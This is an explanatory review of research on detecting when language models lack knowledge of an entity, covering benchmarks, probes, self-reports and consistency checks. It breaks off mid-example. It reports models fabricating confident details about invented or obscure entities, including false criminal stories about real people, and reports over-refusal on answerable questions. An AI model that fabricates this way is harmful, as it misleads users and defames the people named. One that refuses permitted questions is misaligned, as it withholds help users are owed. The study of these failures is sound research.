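# Detecting when language models answer about entities they lack knowledge of

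## What it means for a model to know an entity

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write about people, places, companies and films from memory. They can also write about names they have learned nothing about, and readers often cannot tell the difference. Researchers have developed several ways to check, usually before the answer appears, whether a model has facts about the *entity*, or particular named thing, in a question.

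Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four small Polish language models "Who is X? Answer in one sentence" (in Polish) about 126 athletes. A third were famous, like the footballer Robert Lewandowski, a third were real but obscure lower-league players, and a third were invented, with names in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Someone asking about Lewandowski or a lower-league goalkeeper wants facts, but if the model has none about the goalkeeper, it is more useful for it to say so or search. Since Lewandowicz does not exist, the model should at least not make up facts about him.

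The Bielik models supplied them anyway. In 2,520 sampled answers, they declined twice and hedged once. Even for the famous names, the largest model got only 19 of 42 fully right under strict grading and 33 under a more lenient rubric. A length limit that cut some answers short explains part of the gap. Bielik is an extreme case, and many other models decline far more often.

A *hallucination* is a confident statement about an entity when the statement is false or the model has no basis for it. *Abstention* is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. A *false refusal* is abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. A model that disclaimed all knowledge of Lewandowski would avoid hallucinating about him, but it would be useless for answering questions about him. Researchers do not always distinguish hallucination from abstention. In *What Hallucinations Have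 We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The other papers could count an honest "I'm not sure" as an error alongside fabrications.

### How facts get into the weights

A language model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment of text and adjusts the weights each time to make the real continuation more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, not from records that someone enters. If enough sentences pair Lewandowski with Poland, the weights shift until "Poland" is a likely continuation after his name. Facts that a model can produce this way, without consulting documents or tools, are its *stored knowledge*,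 and answering from them alone is *closed-book* answering.

A model's weights can store only a limited amount of factual knowledge, roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter according to estimates cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). Storing a founding year takes about 9 bits even if the model can already narrow it to the last five centuries, because nothing else the model has learned implies the exact year. Li tested open models on about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, while newer models did no measurably better than older ones of the same size.

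Repetition also affects whether a model retains a fact. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised that probability slightly, but the gain decayed unless the fact appeared again.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made the best-known measurement of this effect on real text in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to more than 55% on questions with about ten thousand.

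Question difficulty does not seem to explain why models do worse on questions with few relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many. The document counts are rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

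*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) later found the same dependence in OLMo, a model with public training data, where the frequency of a fact strongly predicted recall across languages. It is harder to say how many exposures are enough. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall climbed between about 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gave somewhat larger models multiple-choice tests on invented facts, and accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Neither figure carries over to a commercial system, because the number of exposures needed depends on the model and the test.

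Frequency only indicates how likely a model is to have a fact, and there are exceptions in both directions. *LMEnt* (2025) found that, over intervals of 20,000 training steps, models learned about 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times and lost about 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

A model can produce a fluent answer about an entity it knows nothing about. Its training data may contain no sentence about Brenda Johnston, but it contains many that give someone's birthplace. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model can complete with "Portland" from the sentence pattern alone. In Li's tests, models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years and to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals, since almost any four-digit number makes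 a plausible year. Training also tends to reward guessing over not answering.

### Four conditions that come apart

"Does the model know X?" can mean any of the following:

1. The entity exists.
2. Its name appeared in the training text.
3. The name is *familiar*: the model processes it as it processes names it has met before.
4. The model can *recall* the fact in question, that is, produce it correctly when asked.

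Each of the first three can hold without the next. For example, a song released last month exists, but a model whose training text ends earlier, at its *cutoff*, can't have learned about it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave several models the titles of 283 songs released after the cutoff and found that internal signals associated with unknown entities were more active on them. The test is imperfect because a new song can share its title with an old one.

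A model can also remain unfamiliar with a name that appeared in its training data. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) compared how often eight models abstained on common names, invented names, and real but rare terms and names that occur at most 15 times in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Abstention rates on rare names correlated strongly with those on invented names (0.78), while rates on common and invented names correlated only weakly (0.31). One of the eight models, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma, so the rare names were in its training data. Abstention is only indirect evidence of familiarity, but these results suggest that a handful of mentions in training may leave a model hardly more familiar with a name than if it had never appeared.

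Familiarity without recall is the most deceptive case. Li and a few peers have for years asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o could tell them that the contest existed, and then made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Li found the same split across hundreds of entities. For the most prominent group, models got names right 73% of the time and founding or opening years 47% of the time; for the most obscure group the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge and few of them give its opening year, so fame does a lot for the name and not much for the date. Each fact needs mentions of its own. (Sometimes the weights do hold the fact and a particular wording fails to bring it out.)

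The third condition can also hold for the wrong bearer of a name. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) gives the example of Abe Lincoln, the name of both a president and a much less popular musician. A model can recognise the name without knowing anything about the musician. Such names are common. The 500 ambiguous names in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) belong to an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entities each, and a model's biography for one of these names can combine claims that are true of different people. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, in *Defamation in the AI Age*, a technologist called Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023 after Bing's AI-assisted search confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist.

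An outside observer often can't tell which condition failed. In *AI hallucinations*, the privacy group noyb (2025) describes how Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Whether those details came from training text or luck, they were not evidence that the rest had any basis. ChatGPT has since begun searching the web when users ask who someone is, and noyb says the murder story no longer appears.

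### Ways of labelling an entity "known"

Testing a detector requires a set of entities labeled as known or unknown to the model. Researchers use four kinds of label, and each kind is wrong for some entities.

| Basis of the label | Unknown entities it marks as known | Known entities it marks as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about attributes | Those where the model guessed well | Those where the model has other facts than the ones tested |
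| Occurrence in the training text | Those whose mentions omit the fact or concern a namesake | Those that the text mentions under another name |
| Wikipedia page views | Those that became popular after the cutoff | Those with few readers but plenty of text about them |
| Real versus invented | Obscure real entities | Real entities that testers took for inventions |

Whether a model answers correctly is the measure closest to what a user cares about. Ferrando and colleagues asked models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge both errors in the table's first row. Discarding the intermediate cases also makes the task more clear-cut than real use, where partly known entities are common. *MoRFI* (2026) keeps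 intermediate cases, but classifies single facts rather than entities. It puts each question to a model after ten different sets of worked examples, taking the model's top answer each time as well as 16 random samples, and sorts the facts into HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown, WeaklyKnown and Unknown. A model might still recall an "Unknown" fact if the question were worded differently. Kim and colleagues found that labels of this sort stabilize after about ten paraphrases.

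Counting occurrences requires access to the training text, which most developers keep private. Even when the text is open, the count can mislead. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the question's entity and the answer appeared together fewer than five times, which is the range where a detector would be most useful, the number of documents naming the entity no longer predicted accuracy.

Page views are public, so researchers often use them in place of counts of how often an entity appears in training data, and some systems use popularity to decide when to search. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared page views with occurrences in OLMo's 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. Over 2,000 entities, the two rankings agreed well (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but among the rarest entities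 the correlation was only 0.10. The overall figure is inflated because the sample includes only the most and least frequent entities of each type, which are easy to tell apart by page views. Page views are a very weak guide to which of two obscure entities appears more often in a model's training data.

Entities are easiest to label in bulk as real or invented. Jung and Gonen cut up real names and recombined the pieces into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash", keeping only those with no exact match in the Dolma corpus. Later checks suggested that 4.6% existed and that 6.9% had variants in the corpus, but removing them did not change the findings. The more serious weakness is that this method counts every real entity as known. Brzezinka guards against this by putting obscure real athletes in a separate group.

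### Activations, probes and AUROC

Many detectors use the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a piece of text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations are computed anew for each text. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples to score new names, for instance by how unfamiliar they are to the model.

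The usual measure of such a detector is *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three unknown names unfamiliarity scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two known names 0.6 and 0.2. The unknown name scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an unknown and a known name, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not show where to set the threshold for abstaining. If the system abstains above 0.5, it will refuse to answer about the known name that scored 0.6 and will answer about the unknown name that scored 0.4.

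The figure also depends on which cases the tester compares. Brzezinka's probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 at telling famous athletes from invented ones, but the number of tokens in the name alone scored 0.61 to 0.68. Cheang and colleagues divided wrong answers by how much they depended on the name in the question. They measured this by blocking information from the name and seeing how far the output changed. "Portland" for Brenda Johnston depends on the name very little, while "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace depends on it heavily because so much text connects Obama with that city. On LLaMA-3-8B, detectors separated correct answers from errors that depended little on the name with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors that depended heavily on the name, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, in some cases no better than chance. These heavily dependent errors made up 14% of answers about the subjects with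 the most page views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest.

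## How often models answer about invented and obscure entities

It helps to know how often models make things up when nothing stops them before comparing ways to detect missing knowledge. This is easiest to measure with invented names, because any detail a model gives about a festival that never took place is made up. Grading an answer about a real lower-league goalkeeper requires research, and good sources may not exist.

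Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench on this idea. It contains 62,411 invented names and technical terms, and they tested 23 models on all or part of it.

### How PhantomBench works

Many names of events and organisations combine a common frame with a distinctive filler, as "Geneva International Music Competition" does. Jung and Gonen's program takes real names from one category, such as conferences or historical events, and counts the two- and three-word sequences in them. It uses frequent sequences, such as "Battle for" and "Methods in", as frames and rarer pieces, such as "Wagner" and "Intelligent Human", as fillers. It then joins them to make names like "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human".

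For technical terms, the program also blends words. It joins the start of "enteric" to the end of "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the new word. This produces "entermolecule chemistry", a nonexistent field that looks real.

Recombination often produces a phrase that already exists. Jung and Gonen found 31,001 of 109,573 candidates in Dolma and discarded them. More than 5,000 of the discarded phrases appeared over a thousand times each. Jung and Gonen then reduced the remaining set so that no frame appeared more than 20 times.

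Only 25,510 of the items in the final set are entities, and all but 441 of those are events. Jung and Gonen left out people to avoid privacy problems, so the results don't cover invented athletes like Brzezinka's "Roman Lewandowicz". Some of the names are clumsy, such as "Hama Battle of Fort". Two people who rated a sample found the invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones, but less specific. Odd names could make the test easier by making a model more cautious, while vague names could make it harder by leading to vague answers.

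Each model gets four kinds of question about a name. For an event, they include "Is 'X' a real event?", "What do you know about the event 'X'?", "What year was the event 'X'?" and "Where did the event 'X' happen?" All but the first assume that the event happened, as a user who has come across the name probably would.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labels each reply as abstaining or not. A reply counts as abstaining if it admits ignorance, points out a problem with the question, asks for context or openly answers about something similar instead. All other replies count as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate is their share of the total. On the existence question, a hallucination is a reply that treats the invented thing as real. In a check on 120 replies, Gemini's labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

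Counting hedged replies as abstentions separates them from confident errors. When Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 favoured this separation, but only four said they had made it in their own work.

When asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model may instead describe the real "death-inducing signaling complex" without saying that it has switched terms. The description may be accurate, but the user is likely to think it answers the question.

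### What the models did

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. On average, they hallucinated on 16.2% of existence questions and 33.4% of questions about meaning. Rates varied widely between models, with Google's Gemma 3 12B hallucinating on 73.3% of all questions and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%.

The other 17 models answered questions about smaller subsets of around a thousand items. The table gives hallucination rates, as rounded percentages, for some of the 23 models on the entity subset.

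| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 32 | 38 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 38 | 26 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 19 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 31 | 14 | 28 |

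Most of these models are much better at denying that an event exists than at refusing to describe it. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 9% of the invented entities as real when asked directly, but gave explanations of 31% of them. Jung and Gonen infer that models fabricate more readily when the question presupposes that the thing exists.

Presupposition probably explains only part of the difference. Questions about dates and places also presuppose that the entity exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less on them than on the existence question. The openness of the question may also matter. Models hallucinated more when asked about a technical term's origin, uses or relation to other ideas than when asked for a date or place. Jung and Gonen suggest that such open questions allow a broader range of plausible answers. Questions about meaning are open too, so the gap between 16.2% and 33.4% may reflect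 both presupposition and openness.

Larger models were not reliably better. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell as size rose from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but jumped at 32 billion, where the model named a place for 43% of the invented entities. Llama 3.3 70B also did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, though the two differ in release as well as size.

Newer models were not always better, either. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four kinds of entity question, but Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than 3.5 on all of them. The 23 models in PhantomBench do not include Gemini 4, which Google has since released, or the commercial models of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the benchmark has no figures for the strongest systems of late 2026.

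Training on a specialist field had mixed effects when Jung and Gonen asked models about invented terms from that field. Google's medical model MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. The legal model SaulLM did worse than its general counterpart, hallucinating on 90% of questions about invented legal terms compared with 64%. The open models that reason at length before answering also tended to do badly, except on existence questions.

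A reply that counts as an abstention can still contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, 11 of which included something false or non-existent. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then made up a story about a derailment near Atlanta airport that had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but about one in six of the replies contained false information, so PhantomBench's hallucination rates probably understate how much of it users would see.

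### Can invented names stand in for rare ones?

Few people ask about invented entities such as "Battle for Wagner", so testing models on them is useful mainly if the results predict how models answer about real but obscure entities, which people do ask about.

The main evidence is that abstention rates on invented names correlated much more strongly with those on rare names (0.777) than with those on common names (0.306), as described in the previous section. Jung and Gonen calculated these correlations over 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of item (terms or entities). For example, a model that often abstained when asked for the dates of invented events also tended to abstain when asked for the dates of rare real events.

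Jung and Gonen also compared how models abstained. Types of abstention include admitting ignorance, suggesting that the user meant something else, asking for context, guessing from the parts of the name, and accepting that the thing exists but declining to give the requested detail. For each model, they measured how much the mix of these types differed between groups of names, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare names, and above 0.4 between either of those and common names.

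This correlation is good evidence for using invented names to compare models or question types. It is weaker evidence about any single name, because averages can correlate strongly even when individual cases vary a lot. It also doesn't show that the abstention rates are equal, since the correlation would be just as high if a model consistently abstained ten percentage points less often on rare names than on invented ones.

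However closely results for invented and obscure entities correlate, a model should always decline to describe an invented festival but should describe a real one if it has the facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that models recall some facts that few training documents mention. A model tuned to abstain on everything that resembles an invented name would no longer give those answers.

### Measuring abstention on known entities too

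A model could get a perfect score on PhantomBench by declining every question, so testers also have to measure how often it abstains on entities it should know. The gap between the two abstention rates shows how selective the model is. Suppose one model abstains on 95% of invented names and 50% of famous ones, while another abstains on 85% and 5%. The first hallucinates less often about invented names, but most people would prefer the second.

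Jung and Gonen made this comparison using names and terms that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models abstained much more on invented items than on common ones. But the three small models that hallucinated least on the full set, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real items. Their low hallucination rates may come partly from a general tendency to decline, and Llama 3.3 70B may look so much worse than Llama 3.1 8B partly because it has less of this tendency.

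However, many abstentions on common items acknowledged that the thing existed but gave no date or place for it. For some technical terms, this is a correct response rather than a false refusal, since a question such as "Where was it discovered?" may have no answer.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has separate tasks for questions a model should decline and questions it should answer. In NonExistentRefusal, the questions are about things that do not exist, so the model should decline. In the paper's example of a failure, a model asked to describe Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, praises its unique collections of novels. Another task, PreciseWikiQA, uses questions with short answers in Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, so a good model should answer these questions.

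Bang and colleagues define hallucination by what the model had access to rather than by what is true. If a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but agrees with its training text, so they don't count it as a hallucination. This definition is hard to apply to real entities when the training text is private. A non-existent shop mostly avoids this problem because no training text should describe it.

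HalluLens also generates new questions for each evaluation. A fixed list of invented names is no longer a reliable test once it is online, because later models may train on it and learn which names are fake. But models tested at different times are given different questions, so their scores are comparable only if a given model's score changes little from one set of questions to the next. PhantomBench is a fixed list, but anyone can use its method to make a new one.

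### Error rates and their denominators

The most recent figures for the strongest current models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. Its AA-Omniscience test covers facts in general, not only facts about entities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. A model can fail a question because it lacks a detail about something very well known. The results therefore show how readily a model guesses when it lacks an answer, but they are only indirect evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar name.

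Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines "hallucination rate" in an unusual way, as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20, its reported hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right wrongly. Its wrong answers make up 20% of all questions and 25% of the questions it tried to answer.

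A second model might give 80 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 5 refusals. It gives more correct answers and fewer false ones than the first, yet its hallucination rate is 75%, because it guessed on 15 of the 20 questions it couldn't answer. Someone choosing a model for everyday questions might well prefer it, but someone who mostly asks about obscure companies has reason to worry about the 75%. On PhantomBench this choice of denominator makes no difference, since no description of an invented entity can be correct.

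The rates for leading models in autumn 2026 range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

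Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. The hallucination rates apply only to the remaining questions, so Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions and Argon to about 2%. Carbon's hallucination rate dropped from 11% to 4% at medium effort, which uses less reasoning.

A model that knows little can also have a low rate. On the AA-Omniscience page, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. To balance knowledge against guessing, Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67, having answered 79% of questions correctly. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, which fits the Gemini figures, Fable guessed wrongly on about 12% of questions, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

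When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. It blamed earlier tests that credited right answers but didn't penalize wrong ones, which rewards developers whose models attempt every question. The current leaders score far above that level, but the scores are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, and added new ones.

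Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that early copies gave a rate of 4.2%, while one from later the same day gave 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 50% for the same model.

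## Asking the model and comparing its repeated answers

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows an entity is to ask it "Do you know X?" or "Does X exist?" The reply takes only a few tokens, but it isn't always reliable.

### Does X exist?

Software can turn the reply into a score. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and open models let anyone read these probabilities. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a question about whether an entity is real, followed by the start of its own answer, "It is". The score compares the probabilities of two continuations:

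p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Here, p is the probability of "real" divided by the combined probability of "real" and "fictional". If "real" has a probability of 0.6 and "fictional" 0.2, p is 0.75. The test pairs 24 invented entities with real ones of the same type, such as two rivers or two companies. On average, p was 0.938 higher for the real entities, and the largest possible difference is 1.

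*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B, using real entities, well-known fictional ones and made-up names like "Rhaela Durcett" and "Dornwick Plateau". Five of the 156 candidates fell on the wrong side of 0.5, including four of the 51 made-up names (about 8%). In PhantomBench, the same model described invented entities much more often than it accepted them as real, so asking the model first whether an entity exists could prevent many fabricated descriptions.

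Further training can weaken this check. After the model was trained on false facts, the gap in the first test fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The model still gave real entities about a 95% probability of being real, so its average p for invented ones must have risen from almost zero to about a third.

Even a correct "yes" does not mean that the model has facts about the entity.

### Do you know X?

Asking a model whether it is familiar with a concept comes closer to what a user needs to know. Luo, Xiao and Ma (2024) tested this on five small open models in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, using the probability of "yes" as the score. When they asked "Are you familiar with" a single concept, the AUROC for telling known concepts from unknown ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. When they quoted a user's whole request and asked if the model was familiar with all the concepts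 in it, the AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.81. Llama 2 13B dropped from 0.85 to 0.32, which is worse than guessing, so the wording of the question matters a lot.

Those models date from 2023. Li and Shi (2026) studied 36 more recent ones in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They first measured what each model could recall about 4,685 people, tools, companies and other entities. They gave the model a name and a short description, such as a job and field, asked what it knew, and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the entity. Another model then compared the reply with a reference text and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the tested model could not have guessed or taken from the description. Replies about invented people earned credit at most 2% of the time.

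Li and Shi also asked models which names they recognised. The models' answers correlated with how famous a name was in general (about 0.6) but not with the model's own record of recognising it (about 0). Answers from different vendors' models correlated with each other at about 0.90, as one would expect if they all reflect fame.

Self-reports can screen out many invented names, which the models almost never ranked above names they knew. They are much less helpful for real people at the edge of a model's knowledge. On average, about one model in eight recognises a given gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and self-reports give little indication of which models do.

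Models' reports about their own behaviour have a similar weakness. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), frontier models' predictions about themselves fitted smaller models about as well as they fitted the models that made them. A model may also give an accurate report without inspecting its own state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that separate internal circuits can answer questions about what a model knows.

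### Estimating the chance of a right answer

A model can also estimate how likely it is to answer correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of getting this estimate.

The first, P(True), scores an answer the model has already proposed. The prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability the model gives to "True". Models tended to score their own answers too high. Adding several of the model's other sampled answers to the prompt for comparison helped, especially when the answers were short.

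The second, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", needs no proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the target for that question was two-thirds. They added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. The training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each estimate only requires the model to read the question.

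For a model with 52 billion parameters, P(IK) trained only on trivia questions separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. The AUROC fell to 0.606 on a story-completion test. Adding examples from that test and two other tasks to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853.

The estimate also depends on information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" It rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model to predict P(IK) using only questions without documents.

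It is less clear how much P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows rather than how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. These differences show that P(IK) contains some information about the individual model, but they are small, at about six or seven percentage points. Li and Shi's results suggest that asking current models directly has the same problem.

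Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models predict whether they would succeed at various tasks, rather than whether they knew facts about entities. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

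Some tests of self-knowledge reveal little about whether a model can tell when it lacks knowledge of an obscure entity. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that the SelfAware dataset uses questions nobody can answer, such as speculative ones. A model could learn to recognise those questions without getting better at noticing that it has no facts about an obscure goalkeeper.

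### Explaining a name and guessing it back

Luo and colleagues developed SELF-FAMILIARITY, a method in which the model explains a name and then tries to recover the name from the explanation. The method does not rely on the model's opinion of its own knowledge.

1. **Extract the concepts.** A program picks out the names and technical terms in the user's request. It joins fragments that belong together, so that "2023", "United States" and "debt-ceiling crisis" become one concept, and drops common words such as "year".
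2. **Explain each one.** The model writes a short paragraph about the concept.
3. **Hide the name.** The program masks the words of the name wherever they appear in the explanation.
4. **Recover the name.** The model sees the masked explanation and must say what it relates to. A search procedure looks only at replies that contain the original name and finds the most probable one. The probability score of that reply is the familiarity score.
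5. **Decide.** If there are several concepts, the program averages their scores, giving the most weight to those with the rarest words. If the result is below a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

Luo and colleagues give the example of Beyfortus, a drug that protects babies against a respiratory virus. When asked what the drug was for, the model Vicuna-13B answered that it treated type 2 diabetes. Under SELF-FAMILIARITY, the model first explained Beyfortus as a hypothetical term combining "beyond" and "fortune", then guessed "beyondwealth" from the masked explanation. The familiarity score of 0.681 was below the threshold, so the system searched the web and gave a correct answer.

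A score of 0.681 is low compared with the 0.960 for ink wash painting, which the model explained well. The Nahel Merzouk protests scored 0.608; the model placed them in Morocco in 2017, but they took place in France in 2023. Because unknown concepts can score this high, the threshold has to suit the model. Luo and colleagues set it for each model using questions about 192 well-known concepts.

They tested the method on Concept-7, a set of 515 questions about 180 concepts from seven fields, including medicine, law and music. 106 of the concepts were real and 74 were fictional. All the fictional ones counted as unknown. For the real ones, GPT-4 compared each model's explanation with a reference text and rated it from 1 to 9, and a rating above 5 counted as known.

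SELF-FAMILIARITY had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 on all five models. Sampling ten answers to each question and measuring their similarity gave 0.65 to 0.87. When human annotators replaced GPT-4 as the judge for Vicuna-13B, SELF-FAMILIARITY's AUROC was 0.89, still the highest of the methods compared. Luo and colleagues estimate that it uses up to 650 tokens per request, compared with 15 for a direct question and 2,000 for ten sampled answers.

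The results are impressively consistent across models, but the models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues also left out models available only through a company's interface, because the search in step 4 requires control over how the model generates text. The method tests familiarity with a concept as a whole, not recall of a particular fact about it.

### Comparing several answers

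Consistency checks compare a model's repeated answers to the same question. A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, so its answers can differ. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions, so repeated answers will disagree.

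SelfCheckGPT takes a passage written by a model and samples 20 more from the same prompt. In the best-performing version, a language model then judges whether each new passage supports each sentence of the original. If 15 of the 20 don't support a sentence, that sentence gets a score of 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, in which 73% of sentences contained an error. On a measure of how well a detector finds false sentences without flagging true ones, their method, SelfCheckGPT, scored 93, while random flagging would score 73. The subjects had long Wikipedia articles, so the test provides little evidence about very obscure people. The method also takes a lot of computation, with about 160 judgements for an average passage of eight sentences. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) presents a version that compares individual facts,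 since a sentence can mix true and false ones.

Two answers can have different wording but the same meaning. *Semantic entropy* measures only differences in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. A language model makes this judgement.
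3. Calculate the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. A simpler version, which needs only the text, uses each group's share of the samples. Suppose a model answers "Where was Brenda Johnston born?" five times:

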